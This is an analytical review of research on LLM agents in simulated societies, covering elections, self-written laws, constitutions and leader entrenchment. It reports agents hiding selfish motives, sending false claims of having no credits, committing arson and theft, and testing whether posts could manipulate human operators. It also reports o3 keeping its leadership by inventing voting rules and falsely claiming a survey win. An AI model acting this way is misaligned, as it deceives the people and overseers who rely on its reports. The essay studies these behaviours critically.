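The request for an agenda makes this likely. It lists three goals for the community: to survive by fishing sustainably, to catch as much as possible and to share the catch fairly. It then calls for principles, quotas and enforcement, step by step. The two published agendas that an altruistic and a prosocial candidate wrote under the honest prompt both include a worked example in which 40 tons divided among eight fishers gives 5 tons each. After the election, every agent reads an agenda like these before deciding how much to catch.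 In the original simulation, a reminder about overfishing helped groups without a leader last longer.

To separate the leader's effect from the agenda's, the researchers could give a leaderless group an unsigned agenda from an earlier game. If the lake survived as well as it did under an elected leader, the agenda would account for most of the gain. They could also keep the leader and remove the agenda. Without these ablations, it is safer to credit the whole setup than the elections alone. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership* (2026), a closely related conference abstract, attributes its gains to structured leadership, which is closer to what this design can show.

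Candidates also write about fines, surveillance and suspended quotas, which no leader in AgentElect can impose. In one discussion, a prosocial leader named Kate points out that Jack, an individualist, has caught 10 tons, far more than most of the others, but she can only ask him to explain himself. Jack replies that he saw an opportunity and will keep aiming for the best outcome for himself while the rules stay loose.

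### Candidates who gave themselves away

Voters strongly preferred candidates who cared about the group. In balanced line-ups, the prosocial and altruistic candidates received between three and four votes a month, and competitive candidates often received none. GPT-4o voters leaned towards altruists, while GPT-4.1 voters preferred prosocial candidates in the early months and supported altruists more in the later ones. Individualist candidates were serious contenders in some Gemini games, especially under deceptive prompts. Vote share and the survival of the lake had a correlation of about 0.85, which Faulkner and colleagues take as a sign of rational voters.

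The voters had an easy task, however, because candidates kept revealing what their angle implied, despite orders to keep it secret. In a published agenda written under the honest prompt, an individualist promises to catch more than anyone else and includes items headed "Manipulation" and "Divide and Conquer". Under the deceptive prompt, an individualist still announces that it will look for ways to evade its own checks. The voters evidently read this, since one objects in the sample election that Jack "looks for ways to bend the rules for his benefit".

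Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each statement in the discussions was cooperative. It rated 36% of statements by GPT-4o's competitive leaders as cooperative under both prompts, compared with 71% and 72% for the prosocial leaders. The competitive leaders did not sound more cooperative when they were allowed to conceal their motives.

This weakens the argument about insurance. Elections can protect a group from a leader whose character it can't see, but only if voters can detect a bad candidate who is trying to look good. In a harder test, candidates would write agendas that don't mention their private aims, so voters would have to judge them by their past catches and reports.

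The deceptive prompt hurt some groups. With GPT-4.1 and eight fishers, elected groups survived 3.3 months instead of 5.4, about the same as groups without a leader, and their welfare advantage over leaderless groups almost disappeared. The lies may not be the main cause, because the prompt's wording seems to have made competitive candidates greedier as well as less open. In GPT-4.1's balanced groups, these candidates caught 13.3 tons a month under the honest prompt and 23.9 under the deceptive one.

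In one report, a competitive leader correctly listed catches that added up to 144 tons from a lake that held 100. It then doubled the 100 to 200, subtracted the catches, and announced that 56 tons were left. The report describes this as an attempt to reassure the group, but it could also have been an arithmetic mistake. The announcement had no effect because the lake was empty and the game was over.

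Candidates who lost an election still drew attention from other agents. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often speakers named each agent or invited it to speak next. In balanced groups, they found no significant difference between prosocial and competitive candidates. In the competitive-leaning group, individualists scored higher than prosocial candidates on a version of the count that gives more weight to mentions by prominent agents. They call these agents influential outsiders, but an agent's score also rises when others criticize it.

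The transcripts are better evidence of influence. After Julia, an altruistic elected leader, proposed the quota of 4.1 tons, Jack, who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6. Emma, the competitive candidate who had lost the election, supported him, and so did three voters. Julia went up to 5 tons and then to 5.5, which gave Jack most of the increase he wanted and raised the group's planned catch from about 33 tons to 44.

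These games also can't show whether an elected leader would try to stay in office against the voters' wishes, because every leader faced a new vote each month and had no power to cancel it. They show which characters voters choose from those the researchers wrote.

### Selfish leaders on Mars

Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, used the same scale of characters and found the opposite pattern. Their agents play Port of Mars, a game designed to study how people maintain something they all depend on. Five settlers share a colony whose health starts at 100 and falls by 25 points every round. Each settler gets 10 coins a round and can spend them on the colony, at one point of health per coin, or on resources that earn personal points. Keeping the colony's health steady costs 25 coins a round, half of the settlers' combined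 income, and random events such as dust storms can do further damage. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise the settler with the most points wins after nine rounds, though the settlers don't know in advance how many rounds there will be.

All five settlers run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, with angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. Without a leader, the colony survived in 81% of games. The settler at −15 degrees spent about 3 coins a round on the colony and finished with 10 points on average, while the one at 60 degrees spent about 7 and finished with 4. Without the planning meeting before each round, survival fell to 71%.

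They then appointed one settler as leader, with no power beyond the title. Depending on the version, only the leader knew about the appointment, everyone knew, or everyone except the leader knew. In all three versions, the colony survived less often as the leader's angle rose, and it did worst under the leaders at 30 and 60 degrees.

Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders persuade others to contribute to the colony while contributing little themselves. In one game, the leader at −15 degrees tells the meeting that the port's health comes first, then privately decides to contribute a minimal amount. Altruistic leaders may have less to add because they already contribute nearly as much as they can.

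The transcripts are weaker evidence for this than they look. The prompt for a private spending decision includes sample answers, one of which is "I will contribute minimally to the port health". In another game, a leader at −15 degrees gives almost exactly that sentence as its reasoning. Each meeting is also written by a single model call that sees every settler's character, rather than by separate agents talking to each other, so the leader's effect on its followers is partly made up by that one call.

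The group did better with an announced leader than when the leader was unaware of the role or was the only one who knew. The researchers' totals of the percentages of games won by each settler under each of the five possible leaders are 414, 336 and 334 respectively. If each surviving game had one winner, dividing by five gives survival rates of about 83%, 67% and 67%. The group without any leader survived 81% of the time, so an announced leader made almost no difference, and the other two versions appear to have made things worse. The researchers conclude from comparing the three versions that a recognized leader matters, but the leaderless figure supports a more modest conclusion.

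One reason this result differs from AgentElect's is that the Martian group always has the same five members, so appointing the selfish settler as leader doesn't add a selfish member. In AgentElect, appointing a competitive leader adds a competitive fisher, and one fisher can take most of the lake's fish in a month. A Martian who contributes nothing withholds only 10 of the group's 50 coins, so the colony can survive a selfish leader if the others work harder. The two results are compatible if a selfish leader does its main damage by taking shared resources, and if what a leader says can sometimes make others give more.

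It is uncertain how far this applies to people. Slumbers and colleagues ranked cultural outlooks by how often players with each outlook used cards that give points at the colony's expense, and found the same order for agents and humans. However, spending on the colony differed strongly by outlook among agents but not among humans.

### People and agents judge the same candidates

Neither simulation measures whether voters can recognize a capable leader. Testing that requires candidates to have a skill before the election that researchers can score. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 748 people in groups of four. Each group discussed the Lost at Sea survival scenario, and its members rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two with the highest ratings became candidates, and the group elected one by ranked voting. The leader's score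 on a new set of survival questions determined everyone's payment. Because all four members answered those questions, the researchers could identify who would have been the best choice.

In half of the experiment, participants saw each other's names, pronouns and avatars, and in the other half they appeared as animals such as Bear or Cat. With visible identities, the elected leader scored 14.5% below the best member on average. About a third of this gap came from groups whose best member was not a candidate, and the rest from groups whose best member ran but lost. Men won 65% of these elections, although they did no better on the questions. With animal names, the gap fell to 10.7% and the men's share of wins to 55%.

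Qian and colleagues used small Gemini, GPT and Claude models to create an agent for each person, giving it that person's survey answers and demographic details. The agents read the human group's discussion and then went through the same election. With identities visible, the Gemini and GPT agents chose the same leader as the humans in about 46% of the groups, compared with 25% by chance. The Claude agents matched the humans in only 28%, but the leaders they chose scored 2.0% below the best member.

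The researchers describe Claude as choosing on merit, but their data suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. They scored each agent group against its own best member, and Claude's agents answered the survival questions very similarly. A man and someone who was not a man tied for the best score in 93% of the Claude groups, compared with 36% of the human groups. When several members are equally good, almost any choice is close to the best one. GPT and Gemini fall between Claude and the humans in both how often such ties occurred and how much their groups lost. Comparing each elected leader with a member drawn at random would show how much skill the voters added.

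Claude's result also depended on what the agents could see. When animal names hid people's identities, its loss rose to 4.2% and 73% of its elected leaders were men. Qian and colleagues suggest that visible identities had prompted the model to correct for bias, and that without them it relied on confident, male-sounding language in the transcripts. The agents judged conversations between people but never took part in them, so the study can't show how agents would campaign.

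The finding still matters for AgentElect, whose voters see names. In the published transcripts that list all four candidates, the altruist is always Julia, the prosocial candidate Kate, the individualist Jack and the competitive candidate Emma. If the names stayed the same across games, some of the preference for Julia and Kate could come from the names rather than the agendas. Assigning the names at random in each game would rule this out.

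## What happens when agents write their own laws?

In AgentElect, candidates promised fines and quota suspensions that nobody in the fishery could impose. In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the lake, five fishers write such rules as code, and the software enforces them, even rules that expel a member. In Emergence World, which the company Emergence AI ran in spring 2026, the ten residents of each town amend a written constitution.

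### One round of lawmaking

GovSim-SelfGovern lasts up to twelve rounds, and all five agents in a game run on the same model. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round to survive. One that catches less draws on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it drops out for good. A round goes like this:

1. The agents choose their catches.
2. They discuss which rules the group needs.
3. Each agent may propose one law, written in Python. Besides capping catches and fining or expelling members, a law can move resources into and out of a common treasury.
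4. The software gives each proposal a test run. If the program crashes or breaks one of the game's basic rules, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to repair it.
5. The agents read a one-sentence summary of each valid proposal and a list of what it would change immediately, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". A majority vote enacts it.
6. The agents record their memories of the round. From then on, the software runs the enacted law in every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

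By default, the fine for exceeding a cap is the whole excess, so an agent that catches 12 tons under an 8-ton cap loses 4. The agents can pass a law that reduces the fine to a share of the excess. The basic rules forbid laws that create resources from nothing, cap a catch so low that the agent would starve, or remove the last member.

The test run catches only problems that appear on the day of the vote. In one game, agents running on Mistral Small 4 passed a law that topped up poor members' accounts, but the program never subtracted the money from the treasury. The law passed the test because nobody was poor at the time. Whenever a member later fell below the law's threshold, the software cancelled the payment because it would have created resources out of nothing.

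### When laws helped

Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity. As in GovSim, the remaining fish double each round, so a group can sustainably catch half of a full lake. Five agents together need 35 tons a round. The last two columns of the table give the share of games that reached round twelve without any member starving.

| Scarcity | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch once capacity settles | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
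|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 tons throughout | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | falls to 65 | 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 56 | 28 tons | 0.0% | 2.5% |

This measure doesn't count a removed member as starved. A group that expels four agents and feeds the fifth has survived by this definition.

Under duress, a group that catches half the lake's capacity every round gets 420 tons over the game, exactly what five agents need, but it must save its early surplus for later. Under fatal scarcity, the same policy yields about 380 tons. Perfect planners could get closer to feeding everyone by also catching the fish that the shrinking lake was about to lose and emptying the lake in the last round, which would give them about 430 tons under Rehm's growth formula. They would have to plan this from the first round and save almost all of the surplus. None of the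 40 groups in the ordinary voting games kept all five members alive.

Under abundance, groups with laws survived 30 of 40 games and groups without them survived 21, a gain of 22.5 points. Rehm matched each game with laws to one without, using the same model and starting conditions. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived, and in 3 only the group without them did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the probability to 21%, so the gain is plausible but not firmly established.

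The effect of laws also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most. Without laws, its groups overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average, compared with 10.4 rounds with laws. Four other models also did better with laws. GPT-5.4 Mini survived every game with or without laws, Mistral Large 3 survived none either way, and Mistral Small 4 survived three games without laws but only one with them.

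Under fatal scarcity, good rules about fishing weren't enough, because the fish that five agents needed were no longer there. If *n* members each take 7 tons from a stock of *S* tons, the next round's stock is:

next stock = 2 × (S − 7n), up to the lake's capacity

The stock holds steady only if *S* is at least 14*n*. A lake of 70 tons can therefore feed five members indefinitely, but one of 28 tons can feed only two. If a group of five removes one member while the lake still holds 56 tons, the lake can feed the other four. If the group waits until the stock has fallen to 30 tons, it has to remove three.

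Rehm's results fit this arithmetic. All seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 reached the end without starvation, as did one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm cautions that these numbers are small, and that groups healthy enough to legislate early might have survived anyway.

### Voting on who has to leave

Agents wrote many laws that would remove members but seldom passed them. Across the three levels of scarcity, catch caps passed 35% of the time and welfare payments 23%. Removal laws whose test run identified a victim passed 1.6% of the time. Under fatal scarcity, agents in the ordinary voting games proposed 118 such laws and passed two.

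Most of the 118 proposals would have removed two or more members at once, often including the proposal's author. The agents who would have been removed voted in favour only 6% of the time. The other agents did so only 18% of the time, so fear of removal can't fully explain the opposition.

Both laws that passed came from groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One targeted a single agent after another member had already starved, and passed 3–1. The other removed Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, who wrote it, and spared only John. It passed 3–2 with three of its four targets in favour, so John must have voted against it. Their group was the only one of the 40 to reach the end without starvation.

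The number of victims was correct, because the law applied only when the stock fell below 28 tons, and at that level the lake can feed one agent. The choice of victims was more arbitrary. A comment in the code describes a fair lottery, but the program ranks members by how many rounds they have been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so their order in the program's list decided who stayed. The voters saw a summary and the names of the victims but not the code, so they had little chance to notice this.

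In 98% of removal laws, the code selects the victims by a rule instead of naming them, and the test run then shows whom the rule would remove. Without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66% of the time when it would remove only others, and 19% of the time when it would remove them. I read this as self-interest at the moment of voting, since many agents were willing to write a general rule but withdrew their support once it applied to them.

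### The same law on a different ballot

Some removal laws contain a condition that hasn't been met yet, such as a stock below 10 tons. Because a test run of such a law removes nobody, the ballot doesn't name a victim. In games with a vote under fatal scarcity, 34% of these laws passed, compared with 6% of laws whose ballot named a victim.

To find out whether the ballot caused the difference, Rehm took a law that one group had enacted and asked the eight models to vote on altered copies of it. Approval was 8% when the law removed a named member immediately and 55% when a lower threshold delayed the same removal. A harmless version, which protected the member it selected, got 60% approval when it took effect immediately and 63% when it was delayed.

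The voters had noticed the removal. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed law mentioned it in their explanations. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, even more mentioned it, and approval of the delayed law was still 35%, compared with 4% for the immediate one.

Adding a line that named the future victim reduced approval of the delayed law to 33%. In a follow-up, naming the voter as the victim cut approval by 39 points, compared with 5.5 points for naming someone else. So the delayed law passes more easily largely because no voter knows that it will be the one removed. An agent could therefore get a harmful law passed by attaching a condition to it. Groups sometimes used the delayed removals they enacted, and 24 of the 66 such laws came from groups that later removed a member.

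Rehm also tested how much a short note at the start of the prompt would change an agent's willingness to accept its own removal. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted it on 34% of ballots without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The community note also describes removal as a virtue when the group needs it and promises a reward, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what wording can do.

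Another note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. It lowered approval for removing a peer by 28 points, because the law on the ballot met none of these conditions. A note saying that the removed agent wouldn't survive for long lowered approval by only 10 points. Under every note, the agents said they saw a moral cost on more than 90% of ballots. Their stated concern hardly varied while their votes changed substantially, so it is a poor predictor of how they will vote.

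### Savings, longer reasoning and a dictator

Three variants of the fatal game changed the outcome. In one, the group began with 100 tons in its treasury. With the 380 tons from steady fishing, that was more than the 420 tons five agents need. The share of groups that survived rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and only three of the eight models survived any game.

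In another variant, the models reasoned at greater length before proposing and voting. Survival also rose to 27.5%, but all eleven surviving groups had reduced their membership, whereas groups that survived with the reserve usually kept everyone. Agents passed 62% of proposed laws instead of 24%, and removal laws became much more successful.

The third variant replaced the vote with a dictator, and the software refused any law removing the dictator. All 32 removal laws took effect, but survival rose to only 15%, a gain that could be due to chance. Qwen 3.5 122B survived four of its five games and Claude Sonnet 4.5 survived two of five, while the other six models survived none. The Qwen games ended with fewer than two members left on average.

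Rehm notes that the dictatorships enacted 3.3 laws per game, slightly fewer than the 3.7 under majority rule, so the variant combines concentrated power with less legislation. Its poor result shows only that removing the vote wasn't enough, and doesn't prove that voting was better.

### Five towns under one constitution

Each town in Emergence World has more than 40 places to visit and offers agents more than 120 actions, from writing blog posts to setting fire to buildings. The simulation runs in real time for up to 15 days, with New York's actual weather and news. All five towns started with the same ten characters, who had the same names and jobs.

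Agents constantly lose energy and die when it reaches zero. They recharge at home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits, and every few days the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more. They can also give credits to each other or steal them.

The agents have other needs too, including "influence". According to their prompt, they can raise it by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or asserting dominance through actions such as punching and intimidating, but violence is criminal. The designers therefore gave the agents both a motive for violence and a rule against it. Some job descriptions also encourage conflict. Flora, the resource strategist, is told to use credits to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals".

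The starting constitution has five articles:

- Agents may amend the constitution if 70% of them vote in favour.
- They must take part in votes and exercise independent judgment.
- They earn a say over resources through tangible work rather than talk.
- They may change their identity but remain responsible for what they did before.
- They earn credits by contributing to the town, and must show evidence of the contribution.

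With ten agents alive, an amendment or any other proposal needs seven votes. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so six others have to agree. The agents have more control than Project Sid's taxpayers had, because they write the proposals themselves.

No model ruled the others. The closest thing to an official was the Town Hall Administrator, a separate language-model program that checked proposals for clarity and duplication and carried out those that passed. Some laws had no effect after they passed. One town voted to create a new member called Lux, and its town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The residents prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared.

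Emergence AI's report gives the number of crimes in each town, defined as successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The company's technical paper gives the numbers of articles added to the constitution.

| Model playing the residents | Crimes | Alive at the end | Articles added | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | moderate activity, with real disagreement |
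| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 | proposals but no votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 0 | few proposals |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | 15 | the most votes, and the most disagreement |

The company ran each town several times but published only one representative run, and didn't say how many others there were. It reports that the broad pattern was the same each time but the figures varied. It also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best, to keep down the cost of a long simulation.

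A town's crime rate did not determine whether its agents survived. Gemini's agents committed hundreds of crimes and all survived. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes but didn't do what was necessary to stay alive. Grok's agents committed far fewer crimes in total than Gemini's, but only because their town lasted four days. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day.

Angelo's headline in *Fortune* called Claude the safest. Claude's town did have the fewest crimes, but it also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the ledger showed that they still had credits. These messages came from only a handful of episodes, because an agent often sent the same plea to several others. The company's total excludes another 11 messages from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims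 to see how others would respond.

### Two readings of 98%

In Claude's town, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that research claims be testable, and a system of reputation scores. Over the whole run, only about seven of the 332 votes were against a proposal.

One reading is that the agents cooperated well. All ten ran on the same model, so they probably wanted similar things, and an agent proposing a law could guess what the others would accept. The town remained peaceful, nobody died, and credits were spread slightly more evenly than in the other two towns with survivors. A committee of people who share the same goals might also pass most of what its members propose, especially if they settle their differences before the vote.

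The other reading, which Emergence AI leans towards, is that the agents approved proposals without scrutinizing them. The company considers 55 to 85% approval healthy and calls anything higher a rubber stamp, though its technical paper adds that the high volume of votes suggests active participation. The agents' prompt, however, had told them to weigh the pros and cons and "not simply vote 'for' everything". Smallville's Isabella, who rarely turned down a suggestion, shows that models can agree to a proposal for reasons unrelated to its merits.

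The voting procedure makes the figure hard to interpret. A proposal passes automatically once it has enough votes, which in this town meant six besides the proposer's. The agents cast an average of 5.7 votes on each proposal, so voting usually ended before the last three agents had taken part, and the record doesn't show whether they would have objected. Still, agents who voted early could have voted no, and in 15 days they hardly ever did.

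Rehm's game offers some evidence that the Claude models don't approve every law. Groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model than the one in the town, passed only 17% of the laws their members proposed. But those laws would have limited the voters' food or removed the voters themselves. Agents may look harder at a law that could hurt them, and most of the laws described from Claude's town required little of the agents who voted for them. The inactivity tax is an exception, but an active agent would not expect to pay it.

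A direct test would be to introduce a few bad proposals, such as one that transfers everyone's credits to its author. If the agents rejected these and still approved the rest, their near-unanimity would look like agreement rather than automatic approval.

Emergence AI didn't measure whether the agents obeyed their 32 new articles. Unlike Rehm's laws, an article in the constitution isn't enforced automatically, so passing one commits the agents to little. The agents could also propose new tools that would change what everyone in the town could do. By the end, the agents in Claude's town had added one such tool and used it six times.

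### Claude among other models

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The company argues that agents took on the behaviour of those around them. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other and 0.4% in the mixed town. The Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town.

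Kade, a Claude agent whose job was to take risks, committed all three. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened her and then stole credits from her twice. Emergence AI calls this "normative drift", which implies that Kade picked up bad habits from its neighbours. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, since Kade didn't threaten or steal from anyone else.

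The evidence that Grok improved is also weak. It comes from one published run and compares three agents with ten. The company attributes the improvement to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but elsewhere in the same paper says the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". Eight of the ten residents committed few crimes, so "low-violation majority" is correct as a count, though "high-violation" does describe the atmosphere that the other two created.

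The company also suggests that mixing models may partly prevent crime from running out of control, since crimes in the mixed town levelled off at 352. But it reports that seven of the ten agents had died by then. With fewer agents left to commit crimes, the levelling off is poor evidence of restraint.

### Mira, Flora and the vote to remove Mira

Flora, the resource strategist, and Mira, a behaviour analyst, committed most of the mixed town's crimes. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. According to the security company Malwarebytes, they declared themselves romantic partners, despaired of how their town was governed, and set fire to its town hall, seaside pier and an office tower. Mira later voted for her own deletion. Emergence AI reports that hers was the deciding vote, and that she described it in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

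Press accounts differ on which town this happened in. Malwarebytes places it in the all-Gemini town and counts the self-deletion among that town's 683 crimes. Emergence AI's report doesn't name the town, and every town had a Mira and a Flora, so the confusion is understandable.

The technical paper suggests that the episode took place in the mixed town, assuming it comes from the published run. The all-Gemini town and Claude's town still had all ten residents at the end, so neither had removed anyone, and GPT-5-mini's agents never voted. Of the two remaining towns, the mixed one and Grok's, only the mixed town had a Mira who ran on Gemini.

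In the mixed town, Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the technical paper attributes to individual agents. The company's report gives a total of 352, and the company doesn't explain the difference. The paper also puts Flora's acts of arson at 28 in one place and 56 in another. The totals are therefore rough, but in every version Flora and Mira committed far more crimes than the other agents.

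Neither their model nor their job descriptions alone account for this. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, had a job description that called for stirring up conflict and suggested physical confrontations as a means, but it committed three crimes, in 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for Flora. Something that happened to Flora and Mira probably mattered, such as their partnership or their quarrels with the town, but these can't be separated using the published figures.

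The prompts also encouraged drama. According to its description, agents should use the arson tool only if their "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a stage direction. A model trained on many stories about doomed couples could continue this one without any stable wish to burn buildings or to die. Mira also tested whether posts on the town's billboard could manipulate the human operators. That behaviour was much discussed too, but it was close to her assigned job of running social experiments.

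Emergence AI calls Mira's vote a milestone. Rehm's ballots are a reason for caution, because one added note could move agents' acceptance of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Mira voted after days of accumulated memories, diary entries and conflicts, any of which could have had a similar effect. Researchers could test the diary's influence by restarting the town many times from the day before the vote, with and without the diary, and counting how often Mira votes for her own removal.

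## Do leader agents entrench themselves or favour allies?

Flora and Mira committed their crimes as partners, but neither held an office, so the episode is weak evidence about how leaders treat friends and rivals. For agents that held an office or had goods to hand out, the evidence of favouritism is much stronger than the evidence of entrenchment. In repeated experiments, agents gave more to those who liked them or shared their group, though no prompt told them to. The only direct evidence of entrenchment is one public episode with OpenAI's model o3, which may have been a mistake. The other reports of agents grabbing power involve characters that were prompted with a motive to do so.

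A simulation can only show behaviour that its rules allow. The table lists what the agent in charge could do in each of the main environments. The last two rows cover Democracy-in-Silico, a simulated legislature, and AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a chat room and work on real tasks for weeks.

| Environment and agent in charge | Extend its term? | Punish rivals? | Reward allies? | Hide information? |
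|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid, election manager | No | No | Only by how it drafts amendments | Yes, by leaving out comments |
| LLM Economist, elected planner | Only by winning a yearly vote | Through the tax rates on their income bracket | Through the tax rates on their income bracket | Yes, about its motives |
| Artificial Leviathan, sovereign | Already permanent | By robbing them | By donating or trading | Hardly, as agents cannot talk freely |
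| SovSim, king | Already permanent | No | No | Only in the misreporting game |
| AgentElect, elected leader | Only by winning a monthly vote | No | No | Yes, in the harvest report |
| GovSim-SelfGovern, dictator | Already safe from removal | Yes, by fines and expulsion | Yes, from the treasury | No special power |
| Emergence World, no leader | No office to keep | By theft, violence or a 70% vote | By giving credits | Yes, in messages |
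| Democracy-in-Silico, legislators and prime minister | By proposing new rules | By proposing limits on the opposition | Through bills | Yes, in speeches |
| AI Village, leader | No fixed rules in 2025 | Only by assigning work | Only by assigning work | Yes, in the chat |

AgentElect's leaders never cancelled a vote, and SovSim's kings never rewarded a loyal peasant, but the rules gave them no way to do either, so the results don't show whether the models would have. Even the kings' seizures hurt all the peasants alike. Borah points out that earlier designs gave every agent the same powers or had the experimenters impose sanctions, so no single agent could use them against the rest.

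Rehm's dictators could entrench themselves, but the members they expelled weren't necessarily rivals. There was too little food for five members, and removal laws in that game rarely named who would be removed.

### Power grabs in a simulated parliament

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) aims to measure how far agents put their own power ahead of the public good. Its society has 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a journalist and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, plays the legislators, citizens and journalist, and GPT-4o plays the mediator. The agents debate and pass bills over ten sessions, with elections in the fifth and tenth. They face a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session. In the ninth, water runs low and a rumour spreads that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

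The researchers varied the charter and the form of debate. Under the minimal charter, a majority decides with few rules to restrain it. The alternative is named after Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, but here the principles are only included in the legislators' prompts. They include avoiding "procedural manipulation that privileges incumbents" and putting public welfare above the survival of one's faction. Debate is either free or run by the mediator, which looks for common ground and drafts a compromise.

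Srinivasan and Patapati scored each society with a program that scans speeches, bills and media reports for eight categories of language, such as suppressing the opposition, bypassing the legislature and manipulating rules ("We must change the rules to prevent opposition delays"). The program grades each instance as low, medium or high in severity, and the weighted total is the Power-Preservation Index.

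| | Minimal charter, free debate | Principles, free debate | Principles, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The written principles halved the index, and adding a mediator halved it again. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that good institutions can align a society of AI agents.

However, their index measures words. A legislator who calls for a ban on the minority party raises it even if the ban fails. Because the program also scans the media, a journalist who reports the demand could raise the index again. Srinivasan and Patapati don't report whether any prime minister lost an election, postponed one or refused to leave, which would be evidence of whether leaders entrench themselves.

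The researchers also assigned the motives. The personas contain childhood traumas, hidden agendas, moral breaking points and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters". They also contain trigger phrases, such as "emergency powers", that can make an agent lose its composure. One progressive legislator begins with a measured healthcare bill, moves to invoke emergency powers during the budget crisis, and in the ninth session demands mandatory compliance under federal oversight. The researchers describe this as psychological degradation under stress, but the model seems to have been following its persona. According to the legislator's published profile, which the researchers compiled partly from the run itself, it advocates "temporary" authoritarian measures when it reaches its breaking point.

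The researchers wrote both the motive for seizing power and the remedy into the prompts. Legislators instructed to put public welfare first talked less about seizing power, but this is evidence of how well a model follows instructions, not of what it would do with power if it had no assigned character. The experiment lacks a control in which agents without personas face the same crises under each charter.

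The numbers are also questionable. Srinivasan and Patapati describe them as averages over several runs, with standard deviations, but their published configuration lists only one run per combination, which isn't enough to calculate a standard deviation. The configuration has twelve combinations covering three electoral systems, but the published figures cover only three combinations, all with first-past-the-post elections, so they don't show whether proportional representation would help. They also omit the combination of a minimal charter and a mediator, which is needed to separate the mediator's effect from that of the principles. The transcript that the researchers present as an example of the principles at work comes from a file labelled "minimal charter".

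### A forum report on 1,000 games

In the forum post *Emergent Leadership and Frame Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (Claude Opus 4.6)*, one person reports running more than 1,000 simulated social games with Claude Opus 4.6 and claims that agents protect their leaders even without a script. According to the post, influence shielded leaders, whose position collapsed only 10% of the time after they made a factual error but 95% of the time after they contradicted themselves. The post also reports that successor agents kept a departed leader's way of framing issues, and that groups with a three-part governing structure were the most stable, at 87.5%.

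Nobody has reviewed this work. The post doesn't describe the games or specify how an agent became a leader, what counted as a collapse or how many games tested each claim. The 87.5% figure equals seven out of eight, so it could come from as few as eight games.

If the 95% and 10% figures are right, they mostly reflect how followers behave. A group that forgives a leader's errors is deferential, and the leader hasn't necessarily done anything to keep its position. That deference would still be worrying, because a leader could tell a falsehood and keep its position by repeating it consistently.

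### How o3 kept its job

AI Digest runs AI Village, where each agent has its own computer, a memory and access to a group chat that the public can join. Its founder, Adam Binksmith, described a leadership dispute in *The AI Village*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The dispute happened during the project recorded in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). The agents were o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

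o3 gradually became the village's leader without being appointed. While the agents were discussing their roles, it gave itself the title of operations lead and began instructing the others. After some users suggested an election, the agents voted on whether to keep it as leader. Opus voted for a new leader, Sonnet voted to keep o3, and o3 apparently didn't vote. Gemini had technical problems and missed the deadline. o3 then announced that it would stay because the stated rules counted a missing vote as a vote to keep the leader, although there were no such rules.

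The agents later surveyed attendees of their event about who should lead next. Without opening the responses, o3 announced that it had won. Sonnet checked them and found that the respondents had chosen a rotating leadership. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents set one up during the break that followed.

This case fits the definition of entrenchment better than anything in the purpose-built simulations, because a leader facing removal twice used false information to remain leader. Its assigned goal concerned a story and a party, and its prompt didn't include a persona that craved power.

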